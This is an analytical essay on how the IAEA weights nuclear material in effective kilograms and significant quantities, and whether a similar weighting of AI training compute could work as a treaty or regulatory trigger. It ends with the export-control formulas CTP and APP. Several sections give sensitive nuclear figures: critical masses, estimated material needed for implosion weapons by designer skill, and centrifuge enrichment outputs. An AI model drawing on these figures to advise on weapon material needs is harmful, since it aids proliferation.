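In 1954 the United States was preparing to export research reactors under President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. A National Security Council directive required the fuel to be of less than weapons grade, which had no official definition. Lawrence Hafstad, the director of reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission, offered one in a memorandum, *Research Reactors for Foreign Application* (Hafstad, 1954). *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium* (Brown and Glaser, 2016) traced the 20% line between LEU and HEU to that memorandum.

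Hafstad estimated that uranium below about 5% could not explode in any quantity, and he considered 10% safe in any quantity. Above that, he gave an approximate formula for the least uranium that could produce an explosion of one kiloton, in a weapon of the type needing the least material:

kilograms of uranium = 2 / C^1.7

C is the enrichment as a fraction. The formula gives 2 kg for fully enriched uranium and 31 kg at 20%. The memorandum recommended that the Atomic Energy Commission place no limit on uranium enriched up to 10%. For uranium enriched between 10% and 20%, it recommended treating a country's holding as insignificant for weapons only up to the quantity given by the formula.

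This is nearly the IAEA's rule of seven years later. Both divide a fixed mass by a power of the enrichment, and the powers are close:

| Enrichment | Weight with the power 2 (IAEA) | Weight with the power 1.7 (Hafstad) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.065 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Somebody might well have rounded the exponent up from 1.7 to 2 so that an accountant could work out the formula by hand, but this is a guess. The memorandum was a secret American document, and Brown and Glaser do not link it to the IAEA's unit.

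Hafstad's limit on quantity did not last. He had assumed that most customers would want very small reactors, but American companies sold several larger ones with cores of 20 to 30 kg of uranium at 20%. One such reactor nearly used up a country's 31 kg allowance before any refuelling. In 1958 the United States began exporting weapon-grade uranium as reactor fuel. The formula would have allowed each country about 2 kg of it, but by 1978 the United States had exported almost 18 tonnes. Policy later returned to the 20% line but not to the weighted limit.

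### Testing the square against critical mass

A critical mass is the smallest amount of material that can keep a chain reaction going. It depends on shape and surroundings, so comparisons usually use a bare metal sphere. In *Definition of Weapons-Usable Uranium-233*, Forsberg, Hopper and colleagues (1998) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory calculated that such a sphere needs 47.5 kg of pure uranium-235, or about 750 kg of uranium at 20% enrichment.

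That is nearly 16 times as much. The square implies 25 times, and Hafstad's power of 1.7 implies about 15. The two Oak Ridge figures alone correspond to a power of 1.71, so Hafstad's approximation was good and the IAEA's square is somewhat too steep. The square gives uranium at 20% a weight of 0.04, whereas a weight based on the critical masses would be about 0.063.

Counting only the uranium-235 would have been less accurate than squaring the enrichment. The 750 kg sphere contains 150 kg of uranium-235, more than three times as much as the pure sphere. Each kilogram of uranium-235 therefore contributes less to criticality when diluted, which a weight proportional to enrichment would ignore. At 20% enrichment, squaring reduces the weight of each kilogram of uranium-235 by a factor of five, while the true factor is about 3.2.

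Below 20%, no power of the enrichment matches the critical mass, which climbs towards infinity as enrichment falls towards a limit. Forsberg and colleagues put that limit at 5.4%, below which a metal sphere cannot go critical at any size. A weight based on bomb physics would therefore be zero for most power-reactor fuel, all natural uranium and all thorium. A safeguards unit can't give these materials zero weight, because a state could enrich the uranium or irradiate the thorium. At the low end, the weight has to reflect how far a material is from being usable, which critical mass doesn't measure.

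The weights track hazard less well across different elements and isotopes. Pure uranium-233 has a bare critical mass of 16.1 kg, about a third of that of uranium-235, yet the unit counts them equally. It also gives plutonium and HEU nearly equal weight. *Technical Realities Confronting Transition to a Nuclear-Weapon-Free World*, a paper by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, estimates how much material is needed for an implosion weapon, in which conventional explosives compress the nuclear material. For a yield of one kiloton, a designer with low technical capability needs 3 kg of weapon-grade plutonium or 8 kg of HEU. A designer with medium capability needs 1.5 kg or 4 kg. By these estimates, 1 kg of HEU is equivalent to about 0.4 kg of plutonium, but the effective kilogram gives uranium enriched to 93% a weight of 0.86.

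The unit gives all plutonium the same weight, whatever its mix of isotopes, which is a small error compared with its others. Plutonium from power reactors contains more plutonium-240 than weapons-grade plutonium does, and this isotope fissions spontaneously and can set off the chain reaction too early. But the Natural Resources Defense Council argues that reactor plutonium still makes powerful weapons, and that an advanced design would need only about 25% more of it.

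### How many effective kilograms make a significant quantity?

Significant quantities (SQs) are newer than the weights. INFCIRC/153 used the term without giving numbers. The IAEA asked a panel of technical experts, the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, to estimate them, and the panel submitted its estimates in 1977, according to Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. For plutonium and HEU, the agency traced the figures to a 1967 United Nations document. The drafters of 1961 and 1965 had neither the panel's estimates nor the UN document.

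An SQ of HEU is 25 kg of uranium-235, which at enrichment e means 25/e kilograms of uranium. Multiplying by e² gives 25e effective kilograms. An SQ of LEU is 75 kg of uranium-235, or 75e effective kilograms. The last column below shows how many SQs a site can hold before it passes the limit of five effective kilograms for a single routine inspection a year.

| Material | Mass of one SQ | ekg in one SQ | SQs in 5 ekg |
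|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or uranium-233 | 8 kg | 8 | 0.63 |
| Uranium at 90% | 27.8 kg | 22.5 | 0.22 |
| Uranium at 60% | 41.7 kg | 15 | 0.33 |
| Uranium at 20% | 125 kg | 5 | 1 |
| Uranium just below 20% | just over 375 kg | nearly 15 | 0.33 |
| Uranium at 5% | 1,500 kg | 3.75 | 1.33 |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 1 | 5 |
| Depleted uranium (0.5% or less) | 20 tonnes | 1 | 5 |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 1 | 5 |

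The values in the third column range from 1 to 22.5, but they would all be the same if the two scales measured the same thing. A total in effective kilograms therefore can't be converted into a number of potential weapons without knowing which materials it includes. Iran's 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% comes to 158 effective kilograms and contains 264 kg of uranium-235, or about 10.6 SQs. The same number of SQs in plutonium would come to about 84 effective kilograms.

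For source material, one SQ equals one effective kilogram. The SQs for natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium are 10, 20 and 20 tonnes, the same amounts as in 1961, so the panel probably carried them over. Ten tonnes of natural uranium contain about 71 kg of uranium-235, close to the 75 kg the agency uses for LEU, and one figure may have been based on the other.

Some of the mismatch between effective kilograms and SQs comes from how the SQ is defined. An SQ of HEU contains 25 kg of uranium-235 whatever the enrichment. As enrichment falls from 100% to 20%, the mass of uranium in an SQ rises fivefold, while the critical mass rises nearly sixteenfold. The mass in one effective kilogram rises 25-fold, which is closer to the change in critical mass. The number of SQs in a stock also drops abruptly just below 20% enrichment. A stock of 125 kg of uranium is one SQ at exactly 20% and about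 a third of one at 19.9%, while the difference in effective kilograms is about 1%.

The comparison is more worrying for the limit of five effective kilograms. A site can hold a full SQ of uranium at 20%, which the agency classes as usable in a weapon without further enrichment, and still face at most one routine inspection a year. At 90%, a site exceeds the limit with more than about a quarter of an SQ. By the agency's own later standard, the drafters in effect set a stricter limit for HEU at 90% than for HEU at 20%.

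### Enrichment work

Enrichment plants measure their output in separative work units (SWU), which express the effort of splitting uranium into a richer product and a poorer residue, the tails. The amount follows from a function of the enrichment x:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

The work is the product's mass times its V, plus the tails' mass times their V, minus the feed's mass times its V. Making 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90% from natural uranium, with tails at 0.3%, takes about 218 kg of feed and 193 SWU. The next table follows that uranium as it is enriched.

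| Stage | Uranium needed for 1 kg at 90% | Share of the work done | ekg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 218 kg | 0% | 0.02 |
| 5% | 19.1 kg | 71% | 0.05 |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 90% | 0.18 |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 98% | 0.54 |
| 90% | 1 kg | 100% | 0.81 |

When uranium reaches 5% enrichment, nearly three-quarters of the work of enriching it to 90% is done, but it has only 6% of the effective kilograms it will have at 90%. The Natural Resources Defense Council puts the share of work at 71% for typical fuel at 4.5% and a target of 80%. The first few percentage points take most of the work because the plant has to process so much uranium-238. The later stages handle a small and shrinking mass.

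For the same reason, the SQ for LEU is large. Cochran calculates that 375 kg of uranium at 20%, which is one SQ on the LEU scale, would yield 79 to 80 kg at 93.5%. That is about three SQs of HEU. The stock would grow from 15 to about 70 effective kilograms.

The effective kilogram does not account for a state's enrichment plants. In 1961 the main enrichment technology was gaseous diffusion, which needs huge buildings and a great deal of electricity. Marvin Miller, whose analysis Cochran quotes, describes a 5,000 SWU-a-year centrifuge plant that could produce 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium annually. It would occupy about 500 square metres and draw less than 100 kilowatts. Fed with 5% enriched uranium, the same plant could produce about 90 kg a year, because each kilogram would need only about 56 more SWU. Centrifuges have made a stock of reactor fuel a greater hazard than it was in 1961, but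 its weight is still 0.0025.

### Chemical form and irradiation

The IAEA's estimated conversion times range from days for plutonium metal to as much as a year for LEU. They depend on the material's chemical form and whether it has been in a reactor, but the effective kilogram depends on neither. Eight kilograms of plutonium count as eight effective kilograms whether they are pure metal or contained in spent fuel that only a heavily shielded plant can process, even though the IAEA's estimated conversion times for the two differ by weeks or months.

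A tonne of fresh fuel enriched to 4.5% comes to about 2 effective kilograms. By the time it leaves the reactor, about 1% of it may be plutonium, which adds another 10 or so. The higher figure makes sense because plutonium in spent fuel has a shorter conversion time than LEU. If a state then extracts the plutonium and turns it into metal, which is the step inspectors most want to catch early, the conversion time falls to days but the plutonium's effective kilograms stay the same.

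Cochran checked the estimates against wartime experience. Los Alamos made the last uranium components for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less, with the rest of the weapon ready, so the IAEA's 7 to 10 days for metal seems reasonable. He thought three weeks was too generous for material in chemical compounds. A state that first had to build a plant to extract the plutonium might still not need long. An Oak Ridge study that he cites estimated that a simple reprocessing plant could be running four to six months after construction began and could deliver its first 10 kg of plutonium about a week later.

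The agency sorts material into categories to decide how often to inspect it. In 2005 it aimed to detect a diversion within one month for unirradiated plutonium, HEU and uranium-233, within three months for the same materials in irradiated form, and within one year for everything else. States with a clean record under the stricter inspection rules of the 1990s could have longer intervals. The legal limit on inspections and the agency's own planning are therefore based on different measures of the same material. Cochran objected that even these detection goals were often longer than the conversion times, and that limited money and resistance from member states kept actual inspections from meeting them.

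### Other ways to rank nuclear material

Rules against theft sort nuclear material into categories by fixed thresholds, while safeguards law uses a formula. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Appendix M to Part 110* reproduces the IAEA's table of categories. Category I, which requires the strongest protection, begins at 2 kg of plutonium or uranium-233, or 5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (HEU). Uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% can reach Category II at most, starting at 10 kg of contained uranium-235. Uranium enriched to less than 10% never rises above Category III, the lowest, even for a hundred tonnes of fresh reactor fuel.

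That would be absurd for safeguards, where the suspect is a state. Thieves, however, are unlikely to have an enrichment plant, and Forsberg and colleagues point out that even the relatively small plant needed for uranium between 10% and 20% enrichment is beyond a group without a state behind it. The table also accounts for radiation. Fuel that was in Category I or II before use may drop one category while its dose rate exceeds 1 gray per hour at one metre. The table's drawbacks are that every threshold creates a jump and that there is no method for adding amounts of plutonium and uranium together.

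The Oak Ridge team proposed a formula of its own for a narrower purpose. Safeguards rules had no equivalent of LEU for uranium-233, so an owner who diluted it with uranium-238 gained nothing by doing so. The team compared critical masses and found that uranium with 12% uranium-233 needs about as large a sphere as uranium with 20% uranium-235. A second method kept the mass fixed and compared how strongly each mixture multiplied neutrons. It gave about 11.5%. The team then proposed to treat a mixture as unusable in a weapon if

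(mass of uranium-233 + 0.6 × mass of uranium-235) / total mass of uranium < 0.12

The 0.6 is 12 divided by 20. Uranium with 10% uranium-233 and 5% uranium-235 scores 0.13 and fails, although its combined enrichment of 15% is below the usual 20% threshold. The effective kilogram adds the two isotopes together, so uranium with 12% uranium-233 gets a weight of 0.0144, little more than a third of the 0.04 for its counterpart with 20% uranium-235.

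A weight of 0.6 for uranium-235 is right only near the 20% dividing line. For pure materials, the theft table equates 2 kg of uranium-233 with 5 kg of uranium-235, a ratio of 0.4. Forsberg and colleagues explain that the ratio shifts because uranium-238 has a nonlinear effect on the chain reaction. No constant weight can therefore be correct at every dilution. They also concede that the 20% line was partly a political judgement, since "weapons physics does not create a clear defining line".

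Critical mass leaves out other properties that matter to a weapon builder. Uranium-233 gives off thousands of times as much heat as uranium-235, and plutonium-239 gives off about seven times as much as uranium-233. This heat can damage the explosives around the material. Uranium-233 also usually contains some uranium-232, whose decay products emit penetrating gamma rays. The Oak Ridge limit doesn't account for the heat or the gamma rays. Charles Bathke of Los Alamos has discussed such questions under the heading of "material attractiveness". Adding each property makes a scale better reflect the difficulties a builder faces, but it also requires measurements that ordinary accounts don't contain.

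### Are the quantities too large?

The Natural Resources Defense Council calls the SQs for plutonium and HEU technically indefensible and wants both cut by a factor of eight, to about 1 kg and 3 kg. In its view, the 8 kg figure for plutonium is the 6.2 kg core of the Nagasaki bomb plus a 30% manufacturing loss, which is implausibly high for modern machining. The same design with a 3 kg core would still have yielded about a kiloton. Britain tested a weapon with a 2 kg core in 1956, and it yielded three kilotons. The group adds that a state can divert material from several places at once, so an alarm threshold should be below the amount needed for a weapon.

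Dividing both figures by eight would leave the ratio between plutonium and HEU unchanged, so this criticism applies to the fixed limits that safeguards law sets in effective kilograms rather than to the weights themselves. A laboratory can hold up to 5 kg of plutonium and still be subject to only a single routine inspection a year. The group estimates that 5 kg is enough for even unskilled builders to make at least one weapon, and the IAEA's own conversion time for plutonium metal is 7 to 10 days.

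Long gaps between inspections have mattered. The IAEA inspected Iraq's HEU fuel in November 1990 and was due back in April 1991. The Natural Resources Defense Council reports that Iraq moved about 26 kg of it between those dates without telling the agency, intending to use it in a crash weapons programme.

Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, defends the agency's figures as tools for planning inspections, and considers it a misreading to describe an SQ as the minimum for a bomb, as people often do. Cutting the plutonium figure from 8 kg to 4 kg, the value he gives for the US Department of Energy, would force the agency, which is chronically short of money, to inspect about twice as often. The 1977 expert panel also offered its numbers as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluation. Moore accepts that a state might still divert enough for a weapon without exceeding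 an SQ, and wants the agency to keep that possibility under review.

The same defence fits the effective kilogram even better, because for most purposes the unit only caps the inspectors' working time. The defence would not work for a training compute trigger. If a compute weight were wrong by a factor of three, as several of the effective kilogram's weights are, a developer with a dangerous model could fall below the trigger and have no obligations to inspectors.

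## What would a weighted unit of training compute have to measure?

A useful weight for training compute would measure how much capability a particular training run gets out of each operation. The effective kilogram weights uranium by its enrichment, which an inspector can measure in the lot at hand. Training runs have no agreed equivalent. The closest idea is "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for the efficiency of the training method. Depending on how the adjustment is calculated, using effective compute can amount to lowering a compute threshold every year or to testing the finished model.

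### The triggers in force

Existing laws count raw operations. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm to society, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its hardware. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York have since written the 10^26 figure into state law.

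An Nvidia A100, an AI chip from 2020, can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so 10,000 of them would reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over five weeks. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate that renting newer chips would cost about $7 million for such a run and $70 million for a run of 10^26 FLOP. These estimates leave out salaries and the experiments that come before the final run.

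In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) doubts three assumptions behind the EU threshold: that training compute can be reliably measured or reported, that 10^25 FLOP separates riskier models from safer ones, and that it will keep doing so. EU rules rely on developers' own figures, as the American order did, and neither set up an independent technical check. The number of models above a fixed threshold also grows quickly. The median projection in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26.

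Even the raw count needs rules about what to include. Developers usually train a model on a huge body of text (pre-training) and then adjust it with a smaller, more specialised dataset (fine-tuning). Under a recital to the EU Act, both count, along with the compute used to generate artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the compute and other firms often fine-tune the same model many times.

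### Does compute track risk?

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that the relation between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She points out that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over other thresholds. She also gives examples of small models beating large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. On one public leaderboard, the average score of the best small models rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

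These examples are weaker than they look because they compare models by size, while the laws count operations. Training compute depends on the amount of data as well as the number of parameters, so a small model trained on a lot of text can use as much compute as a large one trained on little. Hooker's better evidence is the techniques that improve a model while adding few or no training operations, such as letting it reason step by step, search a database or use other software. She cites an estimate that some of these improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times the training compute would. The count also leaves out changes that make a model safer, so two models can have the same total even if only one was trained to refuse dangerous requests.

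Hooker's essay appeared in July 2024, and Heim and Koessler replied the following month. They accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk, since it correlates imperfectly with a model's prediction error, as does prediction error with capability, and capability with risk. They argue that a trigger should only be a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, and that tests of those models should then determine which precautions are necessary. For this purpose, compute has advantages that better proxies lack. A developer can calculate it before training starts, a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model, and cutting it makes the model worse unless the method improves. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes the same view, and adds that compute thresholds should not define the conditions under which a risky activity may go ahead.

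This is a good answer for models above the line. If one turns out to be harmless, the developer has wasted some effort on tests, and it can argue under the EU Act that its model poses no systemic risk. The answer is much weaker for dangerous models below the line, because nobody is obliged to test them. The Commission can still classify such a model as risky on other grounds, including its number of users. A treaty that relied on compute alone would have no such fallback. More efficient training methods would let stronger and stronger models stay below the line, which is the problem a weight is supposed to solve.

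A weight on training compute would not account for operations performed after training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes how a model trained below the threshold could match one above it if its user runs it with far more compute. This has limits, as a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual compute for each answer might not benefit from most of it. A trigger that included this compute would depend on how people use the model as well as how the developer made it, so it would be a different rule and harder to enforce.

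### Hardware efficiency and algorithmic efficiency

The EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend its thresholds in light of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", as if the two had the same effect. Heim and Koessler suspect that this reflects a misunderstanding, and they seem to be right.

Better hardware performs the same operations faster or for less money. By one estimate, the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. On that trend, a $7 million training run would cost $3.5 million after about two years, but the resulting model would be no more capable. More people could afford to make it, which may be a reason to change the rules, but the number of operations needed for a given capability would be the same. Centrifuges similarly made uranium enrichment cheaper, but uranium enriched to 5% is the same material whichever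 kind of plant produced it.

A weight for hardware therefore belongs in a limit on chips or clusters, which is measured in operations per second. Executive Order 14110 also had such a limit, for clusters above 10^20 operations per second with fast networking. At full speed, a cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days. Adding up different chips is also difficult, partly because of the precision of the numbers they work with.

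Algorithmic efficiency, the kind that matters for a limit on training runs, changes what a given number of operations achieves. A developer who improves the model's architecture (how its parameters connect), the procedure for adjusting those parameters, or the selection of data might need only half the compute for the same result.

### Effective compute and the falling threshold

Write C for the operations a developer used and A for the algorithmic efficiency factor. Effective compute is then

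E = C × A

where A is the compute that a reference method would have needed for the same performance, divided by C. Suppose the reference method needs 4 × 10^25 FLOP to reach a certain score and a newer method gets there with 10^25. A is 4, and the newer run has an effective compute of 4 × 10^25.

The simplest way to put this into a treaty would be a published table of factors by year, A(t), to apply to every run. The duty would begin when C × A(t) ≥ T, for some trigger T. Dividing both sides by A(t) gives

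C ≥ T / A(t)

which is a threshold on raw compute that falls as A(t) rises. The next table follows a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP under a trigger of 10^26. It assumes for the sake of arithmetic that A doubles every year.

| Year | A(t) | Effective compute of the run | Equivalent raw threshold | Duty applies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 × 10^25 | 10^26 | no |
| 1 | 2 | 6 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | no |
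| 2 | 4 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 | yes |
| 3 | 8 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 1.25 × 10^25 | yes |

Comparing the third column with 10^26 always gives the same result as comparing 3 × 10^25 with the fourth column. The negotiators could therefore write the fourth column into the treaty and drop the unit, which would be easier to explain. The unit would add something only if the treaty summed runs from different years, for example to cap a country's total, because an old run would then count for less than a new one of the same size.

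A falling threshold may still be good policy. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a worldwide mechanism to pause AI development, recommends that regulators be able to revise thresholds quickly for this reason. But Heim and Koessler caution that algorithmic progress sets only the fastest rate at which a threshold might need to fall. If society gets better at defending itself, a model of the same capability becomes less dangerous. A lower threshold also covers more start-ups and academics, and regulators would have more models to supervise than the projections for a fixed threshold suggest.

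A table of yearly factors can't distinguish between two runs from the same year. Suppose two developers each use 2 × 10^25 FLOP in year 2, when the table's factor is 4. Both runs count as 8 × 10^25, which is below a trigger of 10^26. If the correct factor is 8 for the first developer's method and 2 for the second's, their effective compute is 1.6 × 10^26 and 4 × 10^25, so only the first should count as above the trigger. Weighting compute by year is like weighting uranium by the date it left the enrichment plant, which would give 10 kg at 90% and 10 kg at 5% the same weight if both left in the same month.

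### Measuring the run itself

One remedy is to calculate A separately for each run from the model's performance, but the weighted figure then becomes a performance score converted into FLOP. A is the compute that the reference method would have needed to reach that performance, divided by C, the developer's own count of operations. Multiplying A by C therefore cancels C and leaves only the reference method's compute.

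Heim and Koessler write that effective compute tracks risk only as well as the performance measure behind it. It also has that measure's weaknesses. Nobody knows a model's performance before training it, so the figure comes too late for duties that should apply during training. If the measure is a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), a developer could make its model do badly on purpose. The alternative is test loss, the error a model makes in predicting text it hasn't seen. Test loss is harder to manipulate and changes more smoothly with compute, but it is further from anything the public would recognise as dangerous.

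The conversion is still useful because a ten-point rise on a benchmark may be a small step or a large one, while a fourfold rise in effective compute is the same kind of step at any level, at least if the underlying trend is regular. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used the conversion in this way.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, required a full round of safety tests whenever a new model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through them. One criterion was at least a fourfold increase in effective compute in areas relevant to the risks. The company planned to track effective compute during pre-training on a weighted mix of datasets, such as coding and science. It would also pause training if a model reached the effective compute of an existing model that needed stricter security, and resume only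 once that security was in place.

Like the effective kilogram, the figure of four set how often someone had to look, while the tests were used to judge danger. Unlike the effective kilogram, it was measured from a baseline that moved up with each full round of tests. A model at four times the original baseline would trigger a round, and the next trigger would then be at 16 times. A moving baseline works for a company that wants to know when to test again, but a treaty trigger would need a fixed one.

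The policy's second criterion was six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements, which Anthropic counted in calendar time because it had no metric for their effect. It called tracking effective compute an open research question and reserved the right to replace the measure. So even a developer with full access to its own models and no reason to deceive itself could quantify only part of its algorithmic progress.

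Anthropic has since dropped the fourfold trigger. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February 2026, mentions effective compute only in the history of earlier versions. The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months instead, and adds a discussion when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those in the latest report. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite and gives no specific reason for dropping effective compute, so the change is weak evidence that the measure had failed.

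Heim and Koessler consider the measure most suitable for internal use, and they also cite OpenAI and Google DeepMind as companies whose safety policies could use it. They recommend against using it in regulation for now. They think it could one day become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance, given agreed methods and a fixed basket of benchmarks.

### What made the effective kilogram workable

If a table of years adds nothing and a performance score is a different kind of rule, a useful weight has to come from facts about the training method that an outsider can establish before or during the run. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) already compares compute with uranium in an appendix. For a weighted unit, the relevant features of uranium are that its enrichment can be measured, the reference is fixed, quantities can be added together, and the weights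 do not change.

#### A measurable property

Enrichment is a single number, and two laboratories that analyse the same sample should get nearly the same result without needing to know how the plant works. For a training run, the corresponding facts would be its architecture, training procedure and data. Heim and Koessler point out that architecture and procedure are hard to quantify and interact with each other, so a given number of layers may work well with one setting and badly with another. Data is at least as hard to measure, because the quality of a dataset has no standard unit. Yet quality matters, since Hooker describes how removing duplicates and poor material can make up for a smaller model.

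Developers can also train a small model on the output of a larger one, which is called distillation. Much of the compute behind the small model's ability then went into training the larger model, perhaps at another company. An inspector who looked only at the small model's training run would miss that compute, and the method would appear remarkably efficient.

Secrecy is also a problem, because a developer that discloses its efficiency factor shows competitors how far ahead its methods are, and the facts needed to check the factor are among its most valuable secrets. A state, by contrast, gives away little when it declares that its fuel is enriched to 4%.

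#### A fixed reference

The reference for the effective kilogram is a kilogram of plutonium, which is available anywhere and doesn't change. For compute, the reference would be a training method and a test. Heim and Koessler give the example of expressing effective compute relative to the test loss of GPT-4. That reference would not work for a treaty, because OpenAI has never published how it trained GPT-4, so nobody else could repeat the training. Negotiators would need a published method and a frozen set of test data that developers had not already used for training.

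They would also need to know how the reference method performs at the scale of the trigger. One run at 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million on the estimate above, and nobody would want the resulting model because its method would be out of date. The practical alternative is to train smaller models with the method and extrapolate using a scaling law, a formula fitted to data on compute and performance. Hooker notes that researchers often fit these formulas to fewer than 100 models, and that predictions of particular abilities have been much less reliable than predictions of test loss.

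#### Quantities that add up

It makes sense to count two lots of half an effective kilogram as one effective kilogram, because a state can combine them. But two models trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP each do not make one model trained with 10^25 FLOP, so a unit for compute should add up the stages of one model's training, not everything a developer trains.

Deciding which operations belong to one model is difficult. Some developers train several specialised models separately and then merge them. Others combine the answers of independent models, or build a "mixture of experts", in which each question passes through only part of a larger model. Hooker recommends counting every expert in a mixture because the final performance depends on all of them, but she found that the existing rules didn't cover this. Many developers also start from a model that another company released, so the operations behind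 the final product may be split between two companies and two countries.

Even within one model, the training stages can't be given fixed weights and added together. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training and another 1%, or 9 × 10^22, on fine-tuning. The raw total is just under 9.1 × 10^24, below the EU trigger. If the fine-tuning is worth a fivefold increase in compute, the low end of the estimate that Heim and Koessler also cite, the model's effective compute is 4.5 × 10^25. Each fine-tuning operation then adds the equivalent of 400 pre-training operations. If the same fine-tuning gave the same fivefold gain to a model pre-trained with one-tenth the compute, each operation would add the equivalent of only 40. An operation's weight would therefore depend on the model it was improving, whereas a kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram whatever is stored next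 to it.

#### Weights that stay put

The IAEA has kept the effective kilogram's weights since the 1960s. Centrifuges have made them somewhat outdated, but no discovery has changed how much uranium-235 is in a kilogram of fuel. A list of weights for training methods would need constant additions. Someone would have to run each new method and compare it with the reference before giving it a weight, and the developers of most concern under a treaty are those using methods that aren't on the list yet. A new architecture could invalidate all the existing weights, and Hooker expects the next large gain in efficiency to come from one.

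A model's factor can also change after training, whereas uranium enriched to 5% stays at 5% in storage. If somebody finds a better way of fine-tuning or prompting in two years, a model already in use becomes more capable without further pre-training. Under a weighted trigger, a developer could complete a run below the limit and later find that the same model had crossed it, so the treaty would have to specify which date counts.

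## Can different chips be counted in one unit?

Regulators can count different chips in one unit if the unit only has to measure how much arithmetic the chips could perform. US export-control officials have done this since 1991 to decide which computers need an export licence. They have changed the formula several times, mostly because technology had changed or they had become concerned about different computers. A single total leaves out properties that matter for AI, such as how fast a chip reads its memory, so officials have added separate limits.

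The main difficulty in adding up chips is precision. A computer stores each number using a fixed count of bits (binary digits). Simulations of weapons or weather often need 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 decimal digits. AI training usually uses much less precise numbers of 16 or 8 bits. Shorter numbers need less circuitry, so a chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second can typically perform 2,000 trillion 8-bit ones. A plain count of operations would therefore rate the same chip twice as high at 8 bits as at 16.

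### Composite theoretical performance

From August 1991 to April 2006, exporters rated computers by composite theoretical performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The Commerce Department's export-control office set out the method in full in the rule that replaced it for most purposes, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The exporter first worked out how many operations each processor could complete in a second (R) and then adjusted for the word length (WL), the number of bits in each number:

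TP = R × (1/3 + WL/96)

The factor in brackets is 1 for 64-bit numbers, 2/3 for 32-bit numbers and 1/2 for 16-bit numbers. The exporter repeated the calculation for every number length the processor could handle and kept the highest result.

The next step combined the processors. The fastest one counted in full, and the others counted for less, depending on how they were connected. If they shared a memory, each of the others counted for 0.75. If they had separate memories, numbers 2 to 32 counted for up to 0.75 each, numbers 33 to 64 for 0.60, numbers 65 to 256 for 0.45, and all later ones for 0.30. Data links slower than 20 megabytes a second generally reduced these figures. A machine with 1,000 identical processors, fast links and separate memories therefore counted as about 353 processors.

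CTP's adjustment for word length gave short operations too much weight. A processor that could perform one billion 64-bit operations a second, two billion 32-bit ones or four billion 16-bit ones was rated at 1,000, 1,333 and 2,000 MTOPS respectively, and the exporter had to use the highest rating. Cheap desktop processors had meanwhile gained multimedia instructions that ran many short operations at once. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that counting these operations overstated a computer's scientific capability by up to a factor of two. As a result, off-the-shelf machines were rated as highly as specialised supercomputers that mattered far more for national security.

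The calculation had also become difficult. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), it sometimes required confidential details of a computer's design, and even with those details experts had trouble agreeing on the answer.

### Adjusted peak performance

The United States and Japan proposed a simpler measure in 2005. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate export controls on arms and on goods with military uses, adopted it that December. The US rule took effect on 24 April 2006. Adjusted peak performance (APP) is

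APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

Here R is a processor's peak speed, in trillions of floating-point additions and multiplications per second on numbers of 64 bits or more. W is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and 0.3 for any other processor. The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT).

Officials based the two weights on measurements of how much of their peak speed computers reached on real applications and on Linpack, a standard test that solves large sets of equations. Vector machines came much closer to their peak than other machines did. The Bureau of Industry and Security called the 0.3 a "rough approximation" over a representative range of applications. W is an efficiency factor like the one a weighted unit of training compute would need, but it applies to a whole category of machines. This was workable because exporters could tell a machine's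 category from its design. A processor counted as a vector processor if it had built-in vector instructions, at least two vector units and at least eight registers (small internal stores) holding 64 numbers each.

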